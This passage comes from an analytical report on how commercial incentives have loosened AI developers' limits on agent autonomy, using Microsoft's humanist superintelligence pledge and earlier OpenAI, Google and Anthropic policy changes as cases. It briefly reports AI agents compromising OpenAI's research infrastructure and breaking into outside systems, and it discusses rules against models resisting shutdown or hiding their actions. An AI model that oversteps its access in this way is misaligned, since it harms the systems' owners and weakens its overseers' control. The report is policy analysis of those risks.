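Companies that sell agents can charge for how much work the agents do as well as for access. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* says that the company's subscriptions and usage-based offers "let customers spend more as they find more value". Usage-based prices usually depend on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agent uses no tokens while it waits for approval, so its seller earns no usage fees during that time.

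In Anthropic's chat service and Cowork, the kinds of output that people delegated most also tended to use the most tokens (a correlation of 0.68). Autonomy may not be the cause, since a large job such as building an app needs both more decisions and more text.

Under a flat subscription, extra use costs the seller money unless it persuades the customer to stay or to buy a larger plan. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its subscription plans first and stopped charging those users for the tokens that the automated check consumes, so selling more tokens cannot fully explain the change. Anthropic also advertised that auto mode users among its business customers completed about 25% more pull requests, though this may be because the most productive programmers adopted it first.

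Usage at OpenAI suggests how much people use agents when someone else pays. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November.

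Until June, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than its researchers. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. More researchers were also running four or more agents at once, which would be hard if each agent stopped for approval before every action. These figures cover OpenAI's own use, not sales, and a customer paying list prices would be choosier. But they give a seller an idea of how much more it might earn from customers who stop supervising each step.

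OpenAI's researchers still often had to help their agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Later figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) indicate that the need for help is falling quickly.

| Time the task would take a person | Completed without help in March 2026 | Completed without help in October 2026 |
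|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A company with these results has good reason to stop supervising some tasks and keep supervising others.

OpenAI also tightened limits on its agents that summer. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service used for training and restored it with more restrictions. In August it confined its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Within a week, Astra's computing power in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59%. Researchers offset about 85% of the drop by shifting computing power to other models. A company gives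 up less by limiting one system when it can use the same resources on others.

Outside AI companies, interest in agents is broad but often shallow. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% were at least experimenting with agents, but experiments cost little and may not lead to a lasting purchase. People who adopt a coding agent can use it heavily. Anthropic reported in a later study that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

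### What people say they want

Usage records cannot show what people would prefer if they thought about it away from their work. Anthropic's June report includes a survey of about 9,700 of its users on what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half hoped for some form of human work alongside AI, such as collaborating with it on meaningful tasks or having a career that still mattered. Just over half hoped AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs.

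These hopes are compatible. An architect might want an agent to file expenses and an assistant to discuss a design with. Limiting the kinds of work an AI may take over would suit such a person better than banning agents or requiring approval for every action.

People who delegated the most to Claude were also the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and sense of meaning in the coming year, though Anthropic cannot rule out that enthusiasts simply delegate more. One in ten respondents thought they would likely lose their own job within a year, while over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. Delegating a task may therefore benefit someone other than the person who used to do it.

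The survey is a poor measure of wider opinion. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, which employ 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also excluded infrequent users, and people who refuse to use AI could not appear in the sample. Women in the sample delegated less than men, even after Anthropic accounted for occupation, so a sample with more women might have shown less delegation.

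Use can shift towards autonomy even while people hope for collaboration, partly because the person who buys a tool is often not the person who works with it. Garner Health, an American company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees through settings that its administrators control. Usage records might then show 550 people working in auto mode, although a few managers made the choice.

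The choices people make for convenience can also differ from what they would prefer on reflection. Someone who approves a fiftieth request without reading it wants to get on with the job, but may still want a say in what the agent does. The many "ask me" rules in Yan's study suggest this.

Developers also influence usage by choosing the defaults. Until August 2026, Claude Code users had to change a setting to work without approving each action. Auto mode, which lets them work this way, is now the default for most users. Anthropic may also show people who had set a different default a one-time message asking whether they want to switch. Further growth in the use of auto mode will therefore be weak evidence that people want it. Records from before August are stronger evidence, because users who worked without approving each action had chosen to change the default.

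### Customers who came for an agent

Nearly all these records come from companies that set out to build agents. OpenAI has publicly set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic sells Claude Code for its ability to act. When either company drops an approval step, it loosens a safeguard but doesn't break a promise to keep its AI non-agentic.

The customers in these figures are also a selected group. People who install a coding agent already want software that acts, and most of them can test its work before anyone relies on it. A hospital that buys a scheduling system because the system can only move appointments does not appear in Anthropic's data. A developer of bounded AI that mainly serves customers like that hospital may face much weaker pressure than these figures suggest, but the pressure may be just as strong if its customers are programmers who could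 easily switch to Claude Code. Sales records from a company that had promised to limit its AI, including records of customers it lost to more autonomous rivals, would be far better evidence of what such a promise costs.

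## Microsoft's pledge of humanist superintelligence and its products since

Even without sales records, Microsoft is the most direct test available of whether commercial incentives erode such commitments, because it promised to limit its most advanced AI and sells office software to customers who can easily buy agents elsewhere. Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, made the promise in the essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* on 6 November 2025. A year later, Microsoft began supplying customers with an office agent that starts work by itself.

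### What Suleyman promised

Suleyman used "superintelligence" to mean AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks. He wrote that nobody he had met could explain how to keep such a system safe, and that people would have to contain it "in perpetuity" because it would keep improving. Microsoft would instead build "humanist superintelligence", systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", with "real restrictions on autonomy".

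His main example was medical diagnosis. According to Suleyman, Microsoft's system MAI-DxO solved 85% of the difficult cases that *The New England Journal of Medicine* regularly publishes for readers to diagnose, while doctors solved about 20% at most and ordered many more expensive tests. He expected a series of such specialised systems to be easier to contain than one general system. A program could be far better than any doctor at diagnosis and still be unable to move money or write software.

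Limiting a system to medicine does not determine who acts on its conclusions. MAI-DxO is a tool if it gives a diagnosis to a doctor who decides what to do. But Suleyman also looked forward to AI that plans in working hospitals and makes treatment available everywhere, and he did not specify which steps a clinician would have to approve.

His other examples were clean energy and an AI companion for everyone that would help people "learn, act, be productive and feel supported". An assistant for study, work and daily life is hardly domain-specific, so the essay allowed from the start for a broad product that takes at least some actions.

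The essay has large gaps as a commitment. Suleyman set no threshold at which Microsoft would stop or slow down, and no penalty for breaking the commitment. He welcomed "accountability and oversight" without naming an auditor. He did not define how much autonomy was acceptable, so "real restrictions" could mean approval steps, fewer tools or a time limit. Much of the wording is also tentative. The systems only "tend towards" one domain, and it is Suleyman's "hope" that the restrictions will avoid some of the risks.

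He was firmer that month in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), an article for the opinion site Project Syndicate, where he wrote that "we must focus on domain-specific superintelligence". This wording rules out more than "tend towards" does, but outsiders still cannot use it to check whether a particular product complies.

Suleyman acknowledged "immense competitive pressure" and a "collective action problem", in which less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely. The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues likewise assumes that precautions slow a team down. Suleyman proposed coordination between companies and governments in response. He also told the news site Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission", and Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft would put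 human control ahead of maximum capability. Microsoft could lose customers by keeping that promise.

### The contract that had held Microsoft back

Microsoft became free to pursue superintelligence itself only in 2025, when it renegotiated its partnership agreement with OpenAI. The earlier agreement had put clear limits on what Suleyman could do when he joined Microsoft in March 2024, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the new team as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up in an expensive and crowded race, but Suleyman's essay, published the same day, rejected "narratives about a race".

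Microsoft thus went from a limit that OpenAI could enforce to one that Microsoft could change alone. The limits had different purposes, though. The contract restricted which systems Microsoft, but not OpenAI, could build, while Suleyman's pledge is about how systems behave.

Microsoft also gave up little when Suleyman made the pledge, because it had no superintelligence to restrict. The pledge may even have helped the company stand out as a late entrant. The essay ends by inviting talented researchers to apply for jobs.

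### From Cowork to Autopilot

Most of Microsoft's office customers use its AI through Copilot, the assistant in programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook. In March 2026 the company announced Copilot Cowork, an agent that users can give whole multi-step tasks. It became generally available on 16 June.

Suleyman's division had announced seven models of its own two weeks earlier, at Microsoft's Build developer conference. The transcript, *Microsoft Build 2026* (Microsoft AI, 2026), lists models for images, speech, transcription and code, which fit a promise to favour specific domains. It also lists MAI-Thinking-1, a text model that the division promoted partly for its "general-purpose reasoning abilities".

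The division was also selling a way to turn these models into agents by using reinforcement learning to train them on a customer's own tasks. Microsoft AI reported that a model tuned this way for the consulting firm McKinsey did better work than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a tenth of the cost. Such an agent may well be specialised, since it learns one company's work, but the announcement sets no limit on how long it may run or what it may do without approval.

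The clearest match with Suleyman's essay was a partnership with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, to develop a health model and use it in the clinic's hospitals. He had given this kind of system as an example seven months earlier.

In November, Microsoft introduced Autopilot at its Ignite conference. Microsoft (2026) describes it as an "always on" agent with its own identity, memory and tools. It can watch a team's chat channels, follow up on emails and manage a project "without waiting for a prompt". For example, it can run a supplier review by drawing up the schedule, preparing the meetings and contacting people for updates. Microsoft first offered it to customers in Frontier, its early-access programme.

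"Bounded" can describe four kinds of limit, and Autopilot's loosest is on starting work unprompted. Its domain is also wide and covers much of office work. A customer's IT staff can tightly limit its actions by deciding what it can reach. Approval is optional. Autopilot "can check with you before key actions", but Microsoft did not specify which actions are key or whether the checks are on by default.

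In the same announcement, Microsoft offers supervised and unsupervised versions of similar work. In customer service, Copilot drafts updates to a customer's case and holds them for a person to review, while agents "take things even further" by updating cases, following up on them and closing them. Microsoft's customers can still choose the supervised version, but the company markets the unsupervised one as a step up.

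Microsoft had commercial reasons to add agents. Rivals already sold agents that started work when an email arrived. Microsoft charges for heavy use on top of its subscriptions, and at Ignite it advertised Copilot as cheaper than Claude and ChatGPT. It also introduced a report that estimates how long a customer's completed tasks would have taken a person and what share of the work Cowork did. These estimates make a product look more valuable the more it does without help.

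Demand for Cowork appears to be wide. Microsoft reported that nearly 80% of the Fortune 500 used it. A company could count as a user with only a handful of employees trying it, so the figure is weak evidence of heavy use within each company. The drug company Lilly is a more informative case, with more than 5,000 people using Cowork each month. Neither figure shows how many customers Microsoft would have lost if it had offered only an assistant.

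### How the wording changed

At Build, Suleyman's division described humanist superintelligence again, in different words.

| Subject | Essay, November 2025 | Build keynote, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the AI serves | "people and humanity more generally" | "people and organizations" |
| Human work | "support and grow human roles, not take them away" | Serve people and organisations, "not to replace them" |
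| Breadth | "tend towards the domain specific" | No general limit |
| Autonomy | "real restrictions on autonomy" | No general limit, but custom agents "that you will control" |
| Control | "keep humanity in control" | "AI that you control on your terms" |
| Competition | "reject narratives about a race to AGI" | A commitment to keep developers "at the absolute frontier" |

The later version keeps the promises to serve people and not replace them, but omits the limits on breadth and autonomy that made the original a pledge of bounded AI.

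The meaning of "control" also changed. In the essay, it meant that humanity could restrain its most powerful machines. At Build, it mostly meant that customers would own the models they had tuned and keep the benefit of their own data. A company can have complete control in this second sense over an agent that nobody supervises.

This is weak evidence that Microsoft had abandoned the limits. A short sales talk leaves out a lot, and the division still publishes the original essay. On the day the essay appeared, Suleyman (2025) also gave a brief definition in *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, emphasising AI that stays "controllable, aligned, and firmly in service". The June wording is close to that definition.

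Microsoft has promised not to replace people, but in February 2026 Suleyman told the *Financial Times* that most tasks that involve sitting at a computer would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months. His examples were accounting, legal work, marketing and project management (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*). By December he had softened this to a forecast that AI would outperform people on "many, if not most" digital office tasks by 2028 at the latest. These were forecasts for the whole industry, not plans for Microsoft's products. But Microsoft now sells an agent that manages projects, and customers can use it to help their project managers or to employ fewer of them, whatever Microsoft says it is designed for.

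### A draft code with firmer limits

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct and asked for public comments over six weeks. It is much more specific about autonomy than Suleyman's essay. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, sets out its main rules for the division's own models, which carry the name MAI:

- A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide its actions from human auditors.
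- Autonomous work must have an agreed stopping condition, and the model may not continue past it or restart without new authorisation.
- A model with access to a computer system should have as few privileges as possible, and must show people any lasting operation before running it.
- If a model can finish a task only by seriously violating the code, it must fail the task.

The second rule supplies some of what the essay lacked, because an outsider could test it by giving an MAI agent a job with a stopping condition and seeing whether it stops.

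Microsoft had been preparing the code for five to six months, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), so work on it began in about March or April. The division was therefore already drafting limits on autonomy when it left them out of its June keynote at Build, which makes it less likely that it had given up on them.

Safety incidents seem to have pushed Microsoft to publish its draft code of conduct. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes the company as saying that recent hacking campaigns by AI agents "prove that there's no time to waste". The draft also appeared as Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were calling for slower AI development (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Public alarm can make caution commercially attractive,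 so the market that rewards AI autonomy may sometimes also reward a promise to restrict it.

Microsoft was not yet using the code to train models in September, and planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year to guide development from 2027. Hennis points out that the draft presents the code as a "north star" and does not guarantee how today's models perform. The draft also makes businesses that deploy MAI models responsible for using them appropriately.

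The code's scope leaves a larger gap, because it covers MAI models but not other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. Copilot's users can choose models from OpenAI and Anthropic, or let the software pick one for each task. At Ignite, Microsoft did not name the model behind Autopilot. If an office agent switched from an MAI model to a rival's, the code would no longer apply, and the user might not notice.

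Autopilot would be a good test of the code if the code applied to it. An "always on" agent that handles recurring work has no obvious stopping condition. A customer could add one by giving each job an end date, after which a manager would have to renew it. An optional check before key actions would satisfy a rule that people must see every lasting operation first only if the customer turned the check on and it covered all such operations.

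Suleyman's essay had presented coordination as the remedy for competitive pressure. In September he called on AI companies to coordinate, which he said meant telling "responsible third parties" how capable their models are. But he declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that its rivals were discussing, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*. He listed practical obstacles to placing independent evaluators inside companies, such as finding a neutral body and deciding what it would do. Ten months after the essay, Microsoft had not publicly committed to any agreement with its competitors.

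### Whether the pledge covers office software

There is a good case that none of this is erosion. Suleyman was writing about machines far more capable than people, not agents that schedule supplier meetings. A modestly capable office agent can do only limited harm even if it works alone, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control might be impossible to stop, so a company could sensibly allow the first while forbidding the second.

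Different people also run the two efforts. The news site GeekWire reported in 2026 that Microsoft had reorganised Copilot, moving Suleyman to AI models and giving a former Snap executive a more senior role. A product that another part of the company designed is hardly a breach of the promise Suleyman's team made, unless that promise bound Microsoft as a whole.

Suleyman has also continued to warn publicly about AI. In the Project Syndicate article, he had argued against a system that could "endlessly improve and run away with itself" in pursuit of whatever purpose it arrived at. In September 2026 he told the BBC that AI without proper management could evolve into a "silicon species" that competes with humans (Hunt, 2026, *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species*). In December he said of safety, alignment and containment, "I think it's the only thing that matters."

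That month he also said that Microsoft was deliberately staying two or three months behind the most advanced models. He gave the high cost of being at the frontier as the reason, rather than restraint. Microsoft's customers can still use its rivals' models through Copilot.

Microsoft hasn't separated superintelligence from office software as clearly as this defence requires. Suleyman's essay listed a companion that helps people act and be productive among the main uses of humanist superintelligence. At Build, his division presented its image model for PowerPoint and its work on agents for Excel as part of the same project, and called the day's announcements "exciting steps on our journey to create humanist superintelligence". Microsoft used the name to sell office products, so it can't reasonably exclude all of them from the question of whether it kept the pledge. But the companion example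 also helps Microsoft, because it shows that Suleyman never promised AI that only gives advice.

Autopilot's safeguards matter more than its label. Each agent has a named manager, and the customer's IT staff can restrict the agent's access or block it at any time. The system logs each agent's sign-ins and actions under that agent's name. Restricted access is the most dependable of these protections because it doesn't rely on the manager's attention. A named manager is responsible for the agent but may not be watching it, and logs only help people find out afterwards what went wrong.

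A check before key actions could stop some mistakes, although Yan's simulation suggests that even a mandatory check would miss many. Such a check, combined with restricted access, might be enough for routine office work. Microsoft's announcement cites no trial measuring how often Autopilot makes harmful mistakes or how many of them its controls prevent.

### How far the pledge has eroded

Microsoft's record on the four signs of a loosened limit is mixed. Microsoft weakened its wording in June by omitting the limits on breadth and autonomy, then strengthened it in September with a draft code that set a more precise limit on autonomy than before. The meaning of "control" shifted towards the customer's ownership of a model. Products moved steadily towards autonomy, from an agent in March that waits for a task to one in November that finds its own work. Microsoft has also left important choices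 to its customers, who decide what Autopilot can reach and can retrain some MAI models.

Commercial pressure is the most likely explanation for the change in products. Suleyman had predicted it, rivals were already selling similar agents, and Microsoft promoted its own agents by comparing prices and counting the hours they worked. The other two explanations have less support. Neither the Build keynote nor the Ignite announcement includes evidence that restrictions on autonomy were no longer needed for safety, and neither mentions a government asking Microsoft to loosen them. Microsoft did cite outside pressure from the hacking incidents, but that led it to propose tighter limits.

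This counts as erosion only if Microsoft had a limit to relax as well as a commercial motive, and Suleyman never set a limit for office agents. If he had written that no Microsoft system would start work without a person's request, Autopilot's launch would have broken that promise. Because he wrote only of "real restrictions", Microsoft can cite the access controls and the named manager as evidence that it has kept its word, and it may be right.

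The pledge appears to have done little to slow Microsoft's move into agents, but nobody can show that Microsoft broke it. The company's description of its aims in June suggests some erosion of the commitment, though the September draft partly reversed that change. The health model suggests that the pledge may still influence what Suleyman's team chooses to build, but a hospital model is also a good business opportunity and doesn't require Microsoft to give anything up.

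Microsoft's pledge will face a harder test from 2027, when the revised code is due to start guiding the development of MAI models. Suleyman expects AI to outperform people at many office tasks in 2027 or 2028, so customers may by then want MAI agents that run indefinitely. The September draft forbids a model to continue past its stopping condition without new authorisation. If the final version keeps that rule, Microsoft will for the first time have a specific limit on autonomy that it could profit from dropping.

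## Limits that other AI developers relaxed

Microsoft worded its pledge so loosely that nobody can show the company broke it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published more definite limits and later changed them, so outsiders can compare the old text with the new. OpenAI's early rules for its language model GPT-3 come closest to a limit on autonomy, because they restricted what customers' software could do without a human check. The other limits concerned weapons, the release of dangerous models and pauses in training. They are only indirect evidence about promises to build bounded AI, but they show how developers treat a costly promise that their rivals have not made.

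### OpenAI's rules for GPT-3

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, admitting them gradually from a waiting list. According to Tingiris (2021), in *Understanding use case guidelines*, OpenAI also had to review and approve every application they built before it went live.

OpenAI was most likely to approve narrow products. Tingiris (2021), in *Addressing potential approval issues*, describes a sample program that could only answer questions from a prepared file, a type that OpenAI's guidelines rated as almost always approvable. OpenAI forbade open-ended chatbots. According to *Is it allowed if I use the API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, this was because people might become attached to a chatbot, misuse it or ask it for medical or legal advice. OpenAI also tightened its rules at times. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that a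 rule change had barred a product halfway through its development.

OpenAI's safety guidance recommended that a person review the model's output "wherever possible" before use, especially in high-stakes fields and for code (quoted in Mind Matters, 2023).

OpenAI gave up most of its advance control in less than two years. The 2022 dates come from the change log of its usage policies.

| Date | What OpenAI changed |
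|---|---|
| November 2021 | Ended the waiting list but kept the review of each product |
| October 2022 | Let developers launch products without waiting for approval |
| November 2022 | Stopped requiring developers to register products, and relied on monitoring for misuse |
| August 2023 | Made business customers "solely responsible" for evaluating output, with human review "as appropriate" |

Three weeks after it stopped requiring registration, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot of the kind it had refused to let customers build.

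For the first step, OpenAI (2021) cited safety progress, including models that followed instructions better and a free filter for harmful content. It also had competition by then, as the Israeli company AI21 Labs had opened a model of similar size to the public in August 2021. Developers that OpenAI turned down gained another option in July 2022, when an international group of researchers released BLOOM, a model of similar size that anyone could download.

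Approval in advance could stop a harmful product before anyone used it, whereas monitoring detects it only after release. But monitoring covers what a product actually does, so it relies less on what the developer discloses than a review does. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the two systems when it made these changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new one protected people as well as the old one.

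The change made it easier to build agents. In March 2023 a programmer released AutoGPT, a free program that used OpenAI's models to plan and carry out a series of steps toward a goal. Under the 2021 rules, anyone offering such a program as a product would have needed OpenAI's approval first. The change relaxed a limit on autonomy, and commercial pressure probably contributed. It is less clear whether the change eroded a commitment, because OpenAI had said from the start of the process that it would allow more uses as its safeguards improved.

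### Google's pledge on weapons

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage. The company promised not to build weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms.

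Google gave up business at the time. It let the Maven contract lapse, and in October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed its entire list of AI applications it would not pursue. Under the new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with international law and human rights. In the post announcing the change, Google's James Manyika and Demis Hassabis described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security.

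Google's rivals had already moved toward military work. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024 and announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril that December. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic agreed to supply its Claude models to them through the software company Palantir.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is less than 0.1% of the $350 billion that Google's parent company took in during 2024, so this contract alone is a poor explanation for why Google relaxed its limits. The prospect of larger cloud contracts and good relations with the government may have mattered more.

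Google offered no evidence that its weapons ban had been unnecessary, and the new wording no longer rules weapons out. The change fits the definition of erosion better than the GPT-3 case does, but the American government is both a customer and an authority with its own aims, and the public record does not show which role influenced Google more. The pledge had also lasted more than six years.

### OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals

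Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model's risk of severe harm as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. It could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower.

In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its safety requirements, saying it might adjust them if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that real-world risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

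OpenAI did not name a rival, but three months earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a strong reasoning model that anyone could download and modify. Anthropic had put a similar exception in a footnote to its own policy in 2024.

The exception rests on marginal risk. If criminals can already get dangerous instructions from one company's model, a second company that supplies the same instructions may add little danger. This reasoning is weaker for agents, because each one can cause its own accidents. If a rival's agent deletes customers' files, it is no safer for OpenAI to sell an agent that does the same.

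Until the 2025 revision, "model autonomy" was one of the four areas in which a high rating blocked release. OpenAI kept a binding category for AI that improves itself, but moved long-range autonomy to a list of subjects for further research, which had no such thresholds. This change drew less attention than the exception for rivals, although it bears more directly on bounded AI.

So far these are changes to written policy, and a company can be stricter in practice than its policy requires. After its agents broke into outside systems in July 2026, OpenAI announced stricter monitoring and planned to revise the framework again, according to TechSpot. The company must now pause some kinds of training and testing if staff cannot rule out a suspected breach within 30 minutes.

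### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the most explicit promise to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. As PC Gamer quotes it, the policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its AI outgrew the company's ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the promise as covering both development and deployment.

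Anthropic loosened several parts of the policy before it dropped the pause. The changes below are from its own change log.

| Date | Earlier rule | Later rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can copy itself and adapt on its own triggers stricter safeguards | It triggers more testing and preparation | Such abilities, at the level first considered, did not need stricter safeguards |
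| October 2024 | Full tests after three months of improvements | Full tests after six months | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests |
| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards are upgraded | The old rule added needless complexity |
| May 2025 | Security excludes only the most sophisticated insiders working for states | It excludes all sophisticated insiders | The main threats did not depend on insiders stealing a model |

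Some of these reasons are plausible, but the timing of the last change looks suspicious. Anthropic narrowed the security standard on 14 May 2025, about a week before it first had to apply that standard to a new model.

The full rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

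Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. In the first, it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless rival, which is also where the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts the least caution.

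Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for relaxing its limits. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the public case for action. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a company acting alone might be unable to meet the highest requirements, such as protecting its models from the most capable state hackers. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition". An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

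Anthropic acknowledged that no rival had yet put it in this position, but it was preparing for a race it thought likely. It was also getting closer to its own thresholds, which made the promise to pause more likely to matter at the time the company removed it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

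In its place, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks, which outsiders would review in some circumstances. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers how its models might act against their instructions inside the company and how it monitors them. Anthropic has also kept strengthening parts of the new system. In April it authorised the trust that helps oversee the company to request outside reviews. In October, almost three months early, it met a goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

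Outsiders can learn from a report that a model is dangerous, but the report does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic describes the roadmap's targets as public goals rather than hard commitments. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

This is the clearest case of erosion among the four. Anthropic admitted that competition influenced it, did not argue that pauses had become unnecessary, and replaced an obligation with disclosure. It argued that it could do useful safety research only by staying among the leaders, so revenue may not have been its main motive. But a company needs customers and investors to stay there, so its safety and commercial motives are hard to separate. Still, at about the same time, Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's request to drop other limits.

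### How often companies keep voluntary commitments

These four cases are well known because developers relaxed their limits, so they cannot show how common that is. Audits that apply the same criteria to many companies give a better idea.

In the study of the 2023 White House commitments, OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, while the average was 53%. That gap suggests companies in the same market can behave quite differently. But the audit is weak evidence about erosion. It scored companies only once, so a low score could mean that a company abandoned a commitment or that it never acted on it. The commitments covered matters such as security and outside testing, and none required human approval for an AI's actions.

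Sixteen companies made another set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Anthropic signed, and its 2026 rewrite is hard to reconcile with the second promise.

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by late 2025. The other eight of the twenty signatories had therefore not kept the simplest part of the agreement, which was to publish a framework. Low scores don't necessarily show that a company broke its commitments, because it could keep them and still fall well short of mature risk management.

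Zhu compared successive frameworks and found that three quarters of the material edits weakened, removed or moved a commitment, which makes Anthropic's rewrite look less exceptional. But counting edits gives a small change of wording the same weight as the loss of a promise to pause.

Together, the audits suggest that partial compliance is normal and that revisions loosen commitments more often than they tighten them. The audits don't provide a failure rate for promises to limit autonomy, because too few companies have made such promises in a form that could be scored.

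### Whether the developers' explanations hold

Developers often reply that their early caution was meant to be temporary. The record supports them on GPT-3. OpenAI wrote in 2021 that it expected to allow "even more use cases over time", and it loosened its rules in stages. Anthropic also calls its policy a "living document". But the public can't tell from such a general warning which promises are provisional. In 2023 Anthropic left its higher safety levels mostly undefined but promised to define them before it needed them. It dropped that promise in 2025. Someone who had relied on the original policy would have expected the rules to become more specific as the danger grew.

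Another reply is that experience showed some limits to be needless. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, published in March 2022, gives this some support. The company had worried a great deal about disinformation, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. It was reasonable to adjust rules it had designed for a different problem.

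The ban on open-ended chatbots, which was meant partly to keep people from becoming attached to them, looks more justified in hindsight. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which is 1.2 million of its about 800 million weekly users. The risk was real, but this doesn't prove that the ban should have stayed, since hundreds of millions of people found the product useful.

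Neither Google nor Anthropic used this reply to justify its largest change. Google argued that the world had become more competitive, and Anthropic argued that it could not meet its highest standards alone.

The most serious argument for relaxing limits is that a careful developer that holds back may only lose customers to careless ones. Suppose a careful developer has 40% of a market and causes one serious accident per million jobs, while its rivals cause three. The average across the market is 2.2. If the careful developer withdraws and all its customers move to rivals, the average rises to 3.

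The argument is much weaker when a company adds a safeguard and stays in business. If the safeguard halves the developer's accident rate, the market becomes safer overall unless the developer loses more than a fifth of its customers, which would take its share below 32%. So even if the argument justifies refusing to shut down, it doesn't automatically justify dropping an approval step that a few customers dislike.

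Google's experience partly supports the argument. After Google left Project Maven, other contractors continued the work, so its restraint kept its own technology out of the project but did not end it. OpenAI's caution with GPT-3 also seems to have set the company back. Bakz Awan, who made videos about the model, said in *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* that the company had "intentionally stunted growth by withholding it". Yet by November 2021, when OpenAI was still reviewing developers' products, tens of thousands of them were using the model, and a year later the company launched the most successful chatbot in the industry.

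Anthropic's record also shows that one company can exercise some restraint on its own. It introduced its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 and found that it could do so alone "at reasonable costs". Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar ones, so caution can spread among competitors, although competition can also erode it. Anthropic responds that safeguards for more powerful models will cost far more, which is possible.

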